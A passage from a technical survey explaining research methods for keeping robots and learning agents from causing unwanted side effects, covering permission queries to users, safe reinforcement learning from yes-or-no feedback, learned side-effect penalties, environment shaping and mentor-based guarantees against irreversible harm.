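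3. It skips a combination if an earlier result already settles it. Suppose that locking the set *L* produced a policy that changes the features *R*. If a larger set contains *L* and has nothing in common with *R*, the same policy is still allowed and still the best. If locking *L* left no policy at all, locking more features cannot help.

With four relevant features there are 16 combinations, and the algorithm solves only five of them:

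| Locked features | Best route | Combinations this lets it skip |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cross the carpet | The 7 others that leave the carpet free |
| Carpet | Move b1, open d2 | Carpet and b2 |
| Carpet, b1 | Move b2, open d2 | None |
| Carpet, d2 | No route | The 3 larger sets that contain both |
| Carpet, b1, b2 | Walk round the boxes, open d2 | None |

The algorithm skips the other 11. Zhang and colleagues prove that it still finds every dominating policy. How much work it saves depends on the map. If there are *n* alternative routes that each cross one carpet, it solves *n* + 1 problems instead of 2ⁿ. In the worst case, the work still doubles with each relevant feature.

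### One question about a few features

Even the relevant features may be too many to ask about. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider a robot that already has a safe policy and may interrupt its user once to ask about *k* features. The user says whether each is free or locked.

Let *Q* be the features in the question and *C* the unknown features that are really free. After the answer, the robot may change the features that are in both sets, but still no other unknown features. Let *u*(*Q*, *C*) be the value of its best policy at that point. The largest regret of the question is

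MR(*Q*) = max over *Q′* and *C* of [*u*(*Q′*, *C*) − *u*(*Q*, *C*)]

where *Q′* is any other question about *k* features. Regret here measures what the robot loses by asking *Q* instead of the best question of the same size. The robot asks the question with the smallest MR.

Earlier, the robot could not use the minimax-regret rule to choose between the carpet and the detour without an estimate of how much the user would mind dirt. This version needs no such estimate because the robot never changes a feature without permission, so a badly chosen question can slow it down but not cause harm.

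In slides about the method, Zhang and colleagues give an example with three carpets and *k* = 2. The robot loses no points if it crosses carpets A and B, and 1 point if it crosses A but goes round B. It loses 10 points on a route that crosses carpet C, and 20 on a route that avoids all three carpets.

| Question | Worst case for this question | Robot's cost | Cost after the best other question | Largest regret |
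|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Only C is free | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A and C | Only A and B are free | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | Only A and B are free | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A greedy method would ask about A and B because the best route needs both. But it is better to ask about A and C, because permission for B saves only 1 point, while permission for C saves 10 if A turns out to be locked.

Calculating MR from its definition requires checking every rival question against every possible set of free features. Zhang and colleagues show that the robot can instead imagine an adversary who picks one dominating policy that changes at most *k* unknown features. The adversary then makes those features free and locks the rest. The regret is the value of the adversary's policy minus the value of the best policy the robot could follow after asking its own question.

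They also prove two theorems that reduce the number of questions to evaluate. Suppose the robot has ten alternative routes, each crossing one carpet and each a little longer than the one before, and it may ask about two carpets.

The first theorem concerns sufficient feature sets. If, for every question the robot can form from a set of features, the adversary's best reply also stays within that set, then the best question from the set is the best question overall. In the carpet example, when the robot asks about any two of the first three carpets, the adversary uses the one left out. These three carpets are therefore sufficient, and the robot can choose from 3 pairs instead of 45.

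The second theorem, query dominance, lets the robot reject questions without calculating their regret. Suppose the adversary's policy against one question changes features that the question left out. If a new question leaves out those features too, the adversary can use the same policy against it and do at least as well. For example, when the robot asks about the first two carpets, the adversary crosses the third. The robot can then reject the 35 other pairs that leave out the third carpet, because none of them can have a lower maximum regret.

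After the user answers, the robot can repeat the process if the user allows another question. Suppose it asks about the carpet and d2 and learns that only d2 is free. It can now reach the switch by walking round the boxes, but this is the slowest of the four routes, so a question about the boxes may still be worthwhile. Before it knew d2 was free, permission to move a box would have been useless. The method doesn't weigh the benefit of another question against the burden of interrupting the user, so the designer has to do this separately by limiting the number of questions and features.

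### Testing the single question

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets in random places. The simulated robot could move up, right, or diagonally up and right. It lost no points for crossing a carpeted square and up to one point for crossing any other, so it usually preferred carpet. The left column and top row had no carpets, which guaranteed a safe route. Over 1,500 trials, they compared the method's questions with those from four alternatives: a brute-force search through every question about relevant features, the greedy method, random questions about relevant features, and random questions about any carpet. They scored each question from 0, for the smallest possible regret, to 1, for a question that could not help.

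The method and brute force both found a question with the smallest possible regret every time, but brute force became much slower as *k* grew. The greedy method was faster than both. It often found the best question when *k* was small but did worse as *k* increased. When *k* was close to the total number of carpets, every method did well because there was little left to choose. Careful selection helped most with questions about four features when all ten were relevant.

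These results concern the worst case, which may be rare. The researchers also measured average regret when the user permitted each change with probability *p*. When *p* was very low, questions rarely helped and the choice between the two methods hardly mattered. When *p* was close to 1, the greedy method did as well as the minimax one, because its optimistic assumption that the user would permit changes was usually correct. For values in between, the minimax questions also gave lower average regret, even though the method does not use *p*.

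A permission can also come with conditions, such as letting the robot open d2 as long as it closes the door again. If the robot may ask about two things, under the greedy method it asks whether d2 is locked and whether it must close the door afterwards. Under the minimax method it asks about d2 and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step. Allowing for such conditions makes choosing a question a much larger problem, but designers can safely simplify it. The robot still computes its policy from the permissions it has, so a rough shortcut can only make the question less useful.

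### Finding a first safe policy

Every route on the map changes something, so before asking, the robot has no safe way to reach the switch. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) address this case in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. Their robot asks about one feature at a time until it either has a safe policy or can prove that none exists. In the second case, it stops and tells the user. To keep the robot from counting staying put as a success, they require visits to goal states in the linear program to add up to at least a set amount *δ*. The robot also has a probability that each unknown feature is free, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

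In the paper's main example, two routes lead to a switch. Both cross carpet 1. The upper route then crosses carpet 2, and the lower route crosses carpet 3. The robot keeps two lists:

- **Routes**, each written as the set of features it changes: {1, 2} and {1, 3}. No safe policy exists if every route contains a locked feature.
- **Blocking sets**, which are the smallest sets of features that would close off every route if they were all locked: {1} and {2, 3}. A safe policy exists if every blocking set contains a free feature.

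Each list poses a set-cover problem, which is to pick as few items as possible so that every set on the list contains at least one of them. A locked feature covers the routes that contain it, and a free feature covers the blocking sets that contain it. Unlike in the usual problem, the robot can choose which feature to ask about but not which list the answer will help to cover. If carpet 1 is locked, it covers both routes and the robot can stop. If it is free, it covers one blocking set, and the robot still needs permission for carpet 2 or 3.

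On the larger map with the boxes, the only blocking set consists of the carpet and d2. The boxes affect how quickly the robot can reach the switch but not whether it can. A robot using the 2020 method would therefore never ask about the boxes, while one using the 2018 method might.

The order of the questions matters. Suppose carpet 1 is free with probability 0.5, and carpets 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each. A natural approach is to pick the policy most likely to be safe and ask about its most promising feature, which here is carpet 2 or 3.

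| First question | What happens next | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet 1 | If it is locked, the robot stops. If it is free, the robot asks about carpet 2 and, if that is locked, about carpet 3. | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7 |
| Carpet 2 | If it is free, the robot asks about carpet 1 and stops. If it is locked, the robot asks about carpet 3 and, if that is free, about carpet 1. | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 2.24 |

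No order does better than 1.7. The natural approach delays asking about carpet 1 because that carpet is the least likely to be free, although a refusal would settle the matter at once.

Finding the best order means planning for every possible combination of answers, which soon takes too long. Zhang and colleagues instead give each feature a score for its expected progress on both lists:

score = *P*(free) × (share of the remaining blocking sets that contain it) + *P*(locked) × (share of the remaining routes that contain it)

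Carpet 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and the other two each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about carpet 1 first. If the answer is "free", it crosses off the blocking sets that contain the feature and deletes the feature from the routes. If the answer is "locked", it crosses off the routes that contain the feature and deletes the feature from the blocking sets.

Theory partly supports this score. The expected number of sets that a question covers never increases as the robot learns more, and for problems with this property, always taking the most productive step is provably close to the best strategy. But the proof applies to each list separately, and the robot doesn't know in advance which list it will be able to finish. Zhang and colleagues have no such guarantee for the combined score.

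The score can also lead to a poor choice. If carpet 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1 each, the score still ranks carpet 1 first, which leads to 2.71 questions on average. A safe policy exists only 17% of the time, so it is quicker to start with carpets 2 and 3 and try to show that both are locked, which takes 2.09 questions on average. A second score produces this order. For each possible question, it estimates how many more questions the robot would need afterwards, taking into account how likely a safe policy is.

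The paper's shortcut for computing blocking sets mistakenly looks only for sets that share exactly one feature with every route. If the routes are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, no such set exists, although locking any two of the three features blocks every route. A program that used the shortcut would find no blocking sets and wrongly conclude that it already had a safe policy. The paper's definition of a blocking set handles this case correctly, and so does re-solving the linear program after each answer.

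### Tests with 10 to 14 carpets

The researchers tested both scores on a 6 × 6 grid with five walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, in 200 random layouts for each setting. They set each carpet's probability of being free at random. With either score, the agent needed nearly as few questions as with the best possible order, and fewer than with the simpler methods. With 14 carpets, finding the best order took about 41 seconds per question, while computing the scores took much less. The second score came closer to the best order than the first, but took slightly more computation.

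The next experiment fixed the number of carpets at 14 and varied how likely the user was to give permission. Searching only for a safe policy worked well when permission was likely, and trying only to show that none existed worked well when it was unlikely. The two combined scores did well throughout. A designer who knows that users nearly always say yes could therefore use a simpler method, but few designers will know that before deploying the robot.

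A final test used a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls, where listing every route was too slow. The robot searched for routes and blocking sets for five seconds, chose a question from what it had found, and used the linear program to check whether it could stop. The second score again came closest to the ideal, this time an imaginary robot that knew all the answers and asked only enough questions to confirm them.

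Once the robot has a safe policy, it can use the 2018 method to look for a better one. This may be necessary because the 2020 method stops at any safe policy, regardless of how good it is, whether the route takes ten steps or a thousand.

### What these methods assume

The most demanding assumption is that the robot knows all the relevant features and how its actions change them. The box-pushing robot has no feature for dirt, so dirt cannot appear in any list of relevant features. An incorrect prediction has the same effect. If a robot with muddy wheels predicts that the carpet will stay clean, the linear program allows it to cross, and DomPolicies never marks the carpet as relevant. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore class both methods as suitable for side effects that are observable and deterministic. For actions with uncertain results, the 2020 paper suggests limiting the expected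 number of visits to forbidden states instead of requiring it to be zero. This makes more policies possible, but the user must accept some risk. Both methods also assume that features change only when the robot changes them.

Permissions must also be independent, and real ones often aren't. A user who minds dirt on one carpet probably minds it on the next. The only harm in ignoring this is extra questions. If carpets 2 and 3 always have the same answer in the example above, a robot that knows this could finish in 1.5 questions on average, while one that doesn't still asks 1.7. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if all the boxes are known to have the same status, the robot can ask about just one.

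The danger is greater when the acceptability of one change depends on another. The 2018 paper mentions a user who lets the robot leave inside doors open as long as the outside doors stay closed, so that the cat cannot get out. If the robot asks about each door separately, this user might say yes both times, assuming the other door is closed. The robot would then count both as free and could leave both open. To prevent this, somebody has to think of the combination and build it into the model as something the robot can ask about.

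Finally, both methods depend on the user answering correctly. Wrongly calling a feature locked slows the robot or leads it to report that the task is impossible, and if the user wrongly calls a feature free, nothing else stops the robot from changing it. Suppose that 60% of features are free and the user gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. A feature that the user has called free is then really locked about 3% of the time, and a route that depends on two such answers has about a 7% chance of doing something the user minds. The robot would still treat that route as safe, because neither method accounts for the possibility that an answer is wrong. The user must also understand the question, and Saisubramanian and colleagues describe finding representations that people can interpret as "largely an open problem".

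### Learning what is safe by trying things out

A robot new to a house often doesn't know how its actions will turn out. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) propose a method called SABRE for this situation. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that has to learn to clean efficiently without ever rolling down the stairs, running over cables or sucking up its owner's belongings, even while learning.

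| | 2018 method | 2020 method | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of actions | Known | Known | Learned by acting |
| Safe policy at the start | Known | Unknown | Known |
| What the user is asked | Which of these features may change? | May this feature change? | Is this action safe in this situation? |
| When the robot asks | Before acting | Before acting | Between attempts at the task |
| Aim | A better safe policy | Any safe policy, or proof that there is none | A nearly optimal safe policy |

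SABRE starts with a set of candidate rules about which actions are safe in which states. Like a KWIK learner, it crosses off the candidates that contradict an answer. If an action is safe under some remaining candidates but not others, its safety is still unknown. The agent follows a policy only if that policy is safe under every remaining candidate or is the safe policy known from the start.

A simple approach would be to pursue the real task and ask whenever the agent reaches a state where it is unsure. Bennett and colleagues point out that this gives no control over how many questions the agent asks or how quickly it learns. SABRE therefore separates learning about safety from doing the task:

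1. It gives the agent an artificial reward for reaching states where the safety of some action is unknown, and an ordinary learning algorithm finds a policy that reaches them using only actions known to be safe.
2. The agent follows this policy for a number of attempts and records the states it sees.
3. A person labels the uncertain actions in those states as safe or unsafe.
4. After several rounds, the agent adds the policies that it now knows to be safe to those it may use, and starts again from step 1.
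5. At the end, it learns the real task using only safe policies.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner knows it is safe half a metre from the stairs. It goes there and later asks whether it could have moved ten centimetres closer. If the answer is yes, it can go that close next time and ask about the next ten centimetres. This lets it find where the danger begins without going over the edge.

If SABRE's assumptions hold, the agent is certain never to take an unsafe action, during learning or afterwards, and its final policy is nearly optimal with high probability. Let *H* be the number of steps in an attempt and *ε* the largest acceptable loss of reward. The bound on the number of labels grows only with *H*² log(1/*ε*), apart from smaller terms and factors that measure how complex the problem is, while the bound on the number of attempts grows at least as fast as *H*⁴/*ε*. Halving *ε* therefore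 at least doubles the bound on attempts but adds only a fixed number to the bound on labels.

Bennett and colleagues ran a small simulation in which an agent could learn about safety quickly on a low-reward path or slowly on a high-reward one. Across 7,000 attempts, SABRE took the low-reward path first and switched to a nearly optimal policy towards the end. It took no unsafe actions and asked for labels on about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. A standard learning algorithm with no safety rules reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, and they designed the simulation to satisfy the method's main assumptions.

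One of those assumptions is that the true safety rule is among the candidates. If every candidate ignores a danger, such as cables, SABRE never asks about it, just as a KWIK learner wouldn't, and the guarantee of no unsafe actions fails. Bennett and colleagues call the dependence on this assumption a major limitation. In the 2023 version of the paper, they also describe the algorithm as "fairly generic and abstract" and say it is not immediately clear how to apply it to practical problems.

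Yes-or-no answers also carry little information. If people could score how safe each action was, an agent could often use a few examples to estimate where danger begins. With only "safe" and "unsafe" labels, the agent remains unsure about everything between the nearest safe example and the nearest unsafe one. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a robot that instead requests the demonstrations from which it would learn most about the constraints it is unsure of. It recovered complicated constraints from a few demonstrations, both in simulations and on real hardware. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes an agent that chooses both which situations to ask about and what form of feedback to request, taking into account how much effort each form requires from the person.

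SABRE's other main assumption is that the agent starts with a policy known to be safe. For a robot vacuum cleaner, this can be as simple as not moving, but a car on a motorway can't safely stop. *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2024) addresses the related danger of actions that are safe now but lead to trouble later. Its agent also learns from yes-or-no answers, but before acting it estimates pessimistically how safe its future steps will be. More recent work still often starts from a known safe policy. The main algorithms in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) require one whose costs the agent also knows. In an extension, the agent learns these costs by following the policy repeatedly, but somebody still has to supply the policy. The 2020 method by Zhang and colleagues can find a first safe policy by asking questions, but only for a robot that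 already knows what its actions will do.

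## Learning from feedback what counts as a side effect

Zhang and colleagues' robots can ask for permission feature by feature because they have a list of features the user might mind. A robot without one can still learn from people's reactions to what it does. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) proposed a method for this in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* and developed it further in their 2022 article. Their main example is the robot that pushes a box over a rug. In this version, the robot's sensors record the type of surface it is on, but it has no information that the surface matters to anyone.

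### Task first, side effects second

The method has four steps:

1. The robot plans the best way to do its task, as if none of its actions could do harm.
2. It collects feedback about its actions, either from a person or by trying them out.
3. It uses the feedback to train a predictor, which estimates a penalty *R*ₙ(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*, including states that nobody has commented on.
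4. It plans again with two objectives in a fixed order. The task comes first, and the robot reduces the penalty only as far as it can without losing more than a set amount on the task.

This amount is the slack, written *δ*. Suppose that the fastest route takes 10 minutes and the slack is 2 minutes. (The numbers are invented.)

| Route | Time in minutes | Penalty | Within the slack? |
|---|---|---|---|
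| Straight over the rug | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Over one corner of the rug | 11.5 | 2 | Yes |
| Round the rug | 13 | 0 | No |

The robot may take up to 12 minutes, so it crosses the corner. Researchers call this ranking lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are equal. The slack relaxes this rule by treating all routes of up to 12 minutes as equally good for the task.

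The robot could instead minimise a weighted sum, time + *w* × penalty, but somebody would have to decide how many extra minutes a clean rug is worth. With *w* = 0.1 the robot would drive straight over the rug, with *w* = 0.5 it would cross the corner, and with *w* = 1 it would go round. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that users can understand and control a slack more easily than a weight.

Once the robot has learned which actions do harm, it can calculate the smallest slack that avoids all of them. It finds the best plan with every action allowed and the best plan without the harmful ones, then takes the difference between their times, which here is 13 − 10 = 3 minutes. If no harmless plan exists, the user has to choose the slack. The robot will use up to the whole slack even for a tiny improvement, so with a slack of 3 minutes it would spend an extra minute and a half to spare one corner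 of the rug. The 2022 article suggests showing users the results of several slacks and letting them choose.

Ranking the task above avoiding side effects seems to match what people want when the harm is mild. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, analysed 180 survey responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car. About 77% of respondents would tolerate a robot that sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and 88% would tolerate a car that drove fast over potholes. Only 57% would tolerate a car that braked hard at stop signs.

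### How the robot spends its slack

The standard algorithm for this kind of problem does not check the total time of a route. It converts the slack into an allowance for each decision,

*η* = (1 − *γ*)*δ*

and permits an action only if it makes the expected result for the task at most *η* worse than the best action would. A robot that lost *η* at every step forever would lose *η*/(1 − *γ*) = *δ* in total, after discounting, so the robot never exceeds its slack. But the rule can also forbid plans that are well within it. With *γ* = 0.95, the value in the 2022 tests, a slack of 2 minutes allows a loss of only 0.1 minutes per decision. If a single turn commits the robot to the 11.5-minute route, the algorithm rules that turn out.

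*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a robot that can protect the rug by wrapping the box. A robot lost 5 points by wrapping the box, exactly the slack allowed, but the lexicographic robot did not wrap it even with a perfect model of the side effects. The paper's own method limits the total loss instead, and the robot using it wrapped the box. On a larger grid with a slack of 25%, the lexicographic robot dirtied the rug in about 97% of runs, while the other robot never did. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites an earlier claim that ignoring the limit on each decision gives up the theoretical guarantee but can still work in practice.

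### What each form of feedback reveals

The 2022 article compares several ways of collecting feedback:

| Feedback | What the robot learns | Cost to the person | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for random actions | How bad each action is | Putting a number on the harm | None from the choice of actions, but the numbers may be wrong |
| Approval of random actions | Whether each action is acceptable | Judging actions out of context | Mild and severe harm can look the same |
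| Corrections | An acceptable action wherever the person steps in | Watching all the time | Every other action in that state counts as harmful |
| Demonstrations | One acceptable way to do the task | Doing the task a few times | Every difference from the robot's plan counts as harmful |
| The robot's own exploration | The penalty for each action it tries | None while the robot learns, but somebody must put penalties in the simulator | Most of the data come from near the robot's usual route |

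Demonstrations can mislead this robot for the same reasons they did in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' tests. If the robot had planned to go round the right side of a table and the owner carries the box round the left, the robot concludes that the right side is harmful, although the owner may have had no preference.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, each with five layouts on a 15 × 15 grid. In one, a robot pushed a box over surfaces that carried a penalty of 0, 5 or 10. In the other, a car could drive fast at a cost of 1 per move or slowly at a cost of 2. Driving fast through a puddle carried a penalty of 5, or 10 if pedestrians were nearby.

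When the robot could avoid all harm, corrections needed the fewest samples. With 500 samples, exact penalties and strict approval, in which the person rejects every harmful action, also greatly reduced the harm. Lenient approval, in which the person rejects only severely harmful actions, did worse because the robot learned nothing about mild harm. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more did not always help. The robot also learned well by exploring, whether it tried a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time.

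In problems where every route did some harm, the researchers set the slack at 15% of the cost of the task. Strict approval worked less well in these problems, because a robot choosing the lesser harm needs to know which harm is worse. In problems where harm was avoidable, they also varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated minimum. A larger slack tended to reduce the penalty and hardly affected the cost of the task.

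These results are encouraging, but a real person would need nearly an hour and a half to give 500 approvals at ten seconds each. The method also depends on the robot recording the right information. When the researchers removed the surface type from the robot's training data, it could no longer learn properly where pushing was harmful.

People can also compare two ways of doing a task and say which is better. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down what a person wants further than demonstrations or corrections can. A demonstration or correction only gives information about alternatives that begin in the same state, while a person can compare any two courses of action, even ones that begin in different states. But the proof is about all possible comparisons taken together, so it doesn't show that one comparison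 gives more information than one demonstration.

The best form of feedback also depends on the person. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), demonstrations are more informative when people act very reliably, and comparisons are more informative when people are less reliable. Because people get tired, the best form may change during a session.

### Agents that choose how to ask

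*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* lets the agent choose the form of feedback as it learns. The agent can request approvals, corrections, demonstrations or a choice between two actions. In some versions, the person can also say whether a harm is mild or severe. The agent works in rounds:

1. It groups similar states together.
2. It picks some states from each group, with more from groups where recent feedback contradicted its predictions.
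3. It chooses one form of feedback for all of these states.
4. It updates its predictions and starts again, until it has used up its budget for questions.

For step 3, it picks the form *f* with the highest value of

*ψ*(*f*) / (*V*_f · *C*(*f*)) + √(log *t* / (*n*_f + *ε*))

Here *ψ*(*f*) is the probability that the person will respond to a request in that form, and *C*(*f*) is the effort it takes. *V*_f measures how far the agent's predictions differed from the person's answers after the agent last learned from that form. The paper calls *V*_f information gain, but because the formula divides by it, a smaller difference gives a form a higher score. The second term raises the score of forms that the agent has rarely received. In that term, *t* is the number of rounds so far, *n*_f is how often the person has given feedback in that form, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by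 zero.

Choosing the form of feedback during learning makes sense because no fixed order worked best in every task. Requesting demonstrations before corrections worked better in a simulated box-pushing task, while requesting corrections first worked better in a task with vases. Approvals and comparisons worked much better combined with corrections than alone.

In the 2026 version of the paper, 30 people taught a real robot arm to carry a soft toy and a hard box past fragile and sturdy objects. Each person tried four methods. Workload is on a scale from 1 to 7.

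| How the robot asked | Average penalty | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Chose both the states and the form | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| Chose the form, with random states | 11.55 | 2.26 |
| Chose the states, with demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 |
| Earlier method, which chose the form by how reliable the person seemed | 5.00 | 2.64 |

The robot did far less harm when it chose both the states and the form of feedback than when it chose only one of them. It also did less harm than the earlier method, but this result is less certain because the difference (1.17) is smaller than the standard error of the robot's average (1.21). The evidence that it reduced people's workload is also weak, because the only statistically significant difference among the four methods was between the one that chose states at random and the earlier method.

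In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, the robot adds the task reward and the learned penalty using fixed weights, instead of ranking the task first. Somebody therefore still has to decide how much delay to accept to avoid a given harm.

In other recent methods, the robot first works out which features the person's teaching has left unclear. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) then asks people to compare courses of action chosen to clarify those features, because comparing takes little effort. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) still uses demonstrations, but the robot explains which feature it is unsure about before requesting them. An owner who knows that the robot is unsure about laptops can show it how to move near one.

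### Changing the surroundings

A person can also prevent a side effect without teaching the robot anything, for example by covering the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call this environment shaping. In their method, the robot plans its task and shows the person some sample runs. If these would do more harm than the person tolerates, the person scores each possible change to the surroundings:

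score = reduction in the penalty − cost of the change

The person tries the change with the highest score, and the robot plans again. If the robot can no longer do its task within the slack, or if the change doesn't reduce the harm, the person undoes it and tries another. The process stops when the remaining harm is tolerable, when no remaining change is worth making, or when the person has tried every change.

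In the researchers' box-pushing test, dirtying the rug had a penalty of 5. Removing the rug subtracted 0.4 per unit of area from the score, and covering it with a protective sheet subtracted 0.2 per unit. If the rug covers 10 units, avoiding the penalty by removing it scores 5 − 4 = 1, and avoiding it by covering the rug scores 5 − 2 = 3, so the person should cover it. The robot's plan does not depend on the rug, so the robot takes the same route as before and loses no time.

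Shaping can help a robot that cannot detect rugs, as long as the person has noticed the problem. It also works when a rug covers the whole floor. The test included 24 possible changes, and after at most five sample runs the person's side of the algorithm found one that prevented all the harm. A robot that learned from up to 500 pieces of feedback did not prevent all the harm, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to feedback because the robot's data did not include the type of surface.

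Shaping is especially useful when many agents share their surroundings. The researchers simulated up to 300 self-driving cars on roads with potholes. Teaching the cars through feedback meant overseeing each one, while filling a pothole helped every car that used the road.

In the survey, 74% of respondents were willing to put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5% would install a sensor that slowed their car near potholes. Of those willing to use the sheet, 64% (just under half of all respondents) would buy it for $10. These are stated intentions, and people may do less in practice.

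A change to the environment that suits one task can hinder the next task or another robot. The person must also predict how the robot will respond, and may need particular skills to make the change. With shaping alone, the robot learns nothing it could use in another house. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) addresses this by treating changes to the scene as feedback. A person can push the robot's arm away from an object or move the object, and the robot can learn from either action.

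### Side effects that build up

The learning method gives each action in each state its own penalty, but some harm depends on what the agent did earlier. Srivastava and colleagues describe a passenger who doesn't mind if a car occasionally drives fast through a puddle, but does mind if it keeps happening. They call such side effects non-Markovian, because the current state and action are not enough to predict them.

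Suppose a trip has ten steps, and the passenger objects only if the car speeds through puddles on more than a quarter of them. The passenger therefore doesn't mind the car speeding through two puddles, but objects to a third. If the car gives every puddle the same penalty, it may waste time slowing down for the first two, and if it gives them no penalty, it may speed through all of them. The car could add a count of puddles to its description of the world, but each such addition makes planning harder, and somebody has to know what to count.

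Srivastava and colleagues instead have the agent learn a finite-state controller, a small program that is in one of a few internal states, called nodes, at any time. People label complete runs as causing no harm, mild harm or severe harm. A function given as part of the problem reduces each step of a run to a few facts, such as whether there was a puddle, whether pedestrians were nearby and whether the car was going fast. The controller moves between nodes as it receives these facts and, when the run ends, predicts its harm label. The agent learns from the labelled runs how the controller should move and what it should predict.

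The agent then plans with both its own state and the controller's current node. It maximises its task reward under two kinds of limit:

- the expected loss on the task is at most the slack;
- the expected number of harmful outcomes in each category *c* is at most *α*_c, which the user chooses.

In a box-pushing test, dirtying up to a quarter of the rug counted as mild harm and dirtying more counted as severe. A controller with eight nodes learned from 75 labelled runs and classified 91% of 305 new ones correctly. With a slack of 20%, the agent did no harm in 10,000 simulated runs, while the lexicographic method caused severe harm in about 95% of runs. With a slack of 15%, the planner found no solution. In the driving test, a seven-node controller learned from 300 runs and classified 89% of new ones correctly, and the agent did no harm even with a slack of 15%.

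The controller can use only the facts that the function provides. If the function leaves out pedestrians, the controller cannot learn that splashing them is worse. Some of the labelled runs must also include harm, in a simulator or in the real world, or the agent would have no examples of it.

### When harm must come before the task

The slack limits how much worse the robot can do at its task, but nothing limits the harm it can cause. Suppose that the robot could knock somebody down the stairs on either the 10-minute or the 11.5-minute route, and that the 13-minute route is safe. With a slack of 2 minutes, the robot takes one of the dangerous routes. Raising their penalties from 10 to a million makes no difference, because the robot considers penalties only after ruling out the safe route as too slow.

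Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to harm that is undesirable but not safety-critical, and say that the ranking may have to change for more serious harm. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes the opposite order for severe safety risks. The agent first discards every action that breaks an active constraint, then chooses the most useful remaining action. With a constraint against knocking people down, the robot would take the 13-minute route. If every route broke the constraint, it would have to stop or ask. Zhang and colleagues' linear program also excludes every forbidden change before finding the fastest route.

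Always ranking harm avoidance above other objectives would be a poor rule for minor damage. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) suggests that a safety limit could be the first objective in a lexicographic ranking, but warns that such rankings suit only objectives that people would not trade off against each other. If keeping the rug clean always came first, the robot would take an hour's detour to avoid leaving a crumb on it.

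Reversing the order would not be enough to make the learning method safe, because the robot, unlike those of Zhang and colleagues, starts by assuming that all its actions are harmless. Until it learns about the stairs, it has no reason to discard the dangerous routes. A robot that learns from corrections needs somebody to stop it before it first reaches the stairs, and one that explores in a simulator will learn about the danger only if the simulator has stairs.

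## Guarantees when mistakes cannot be undone

A robot that learns from corrections improves by making mistakes, but a correction comes too late if the first mistake seriously injures someone. A few researchers have worked out what an agent can guarantee when some mistakes are permanent but a mentor will show it the right action on request. An agent that asked at every step would be as safe as its mentor, but the mentor would have to choose every action. The aim is for the agent to stay nearly as safe while asking at a smaller and smaller share of steps.

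### Chances of survival multiply

Plaut and colleagues use the word "catastrophe" for any harm that nobody can repair, including small-scale harm such as crashing a robotic vehicle. In their 2024 model, an agent acts for *T* steps. At each step:

1. The agent observes its situation *x*ₜ, which is a list of *n* numbers.
2. It either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, who shows the action that the mentor's own policy takes in that situation.
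3. It gets a payoff *μ*ₜ between 0 and 1. This is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet.

The agent's chance of getting through all *T* steps is the product of its payoffs, *μ*₁ × *μ*₂ × … × *μ*_T. With payoffs of 0.99, 1 and 0.95, for example, it is about 0.94. The risks at different steps don't have to be independent, because each payoff is conditional on nothing having gone wrong so far.

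The agent never observes these payoffs. Similarly, a driver who overtakes on a blind bend and survives does not find out how likely a crash was. The agent can therefore learn only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own:

*R* = ∏ *μ*ₜ(mentor's action) − ∏ *μ*ₜ(agent's action)

Plaut and colleagues want this total to approach zero as *T* grows. The usual goal in learning theory is much less strict and requires only that the average regret per step approach zero. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, and each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. Its average loss is only 0.00001 per step, but its chance of surviving all 1,000 mistakes is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

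### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Plaut and colleagues first prove an impossibility theorem. If the share of steps at which an agent asks for help approaches zero, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1. This means that in some environments, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one.

The theorem holds even under local generalization, the assumption that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation makes the outcome worse by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. It also holds if the agent knows *L* and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

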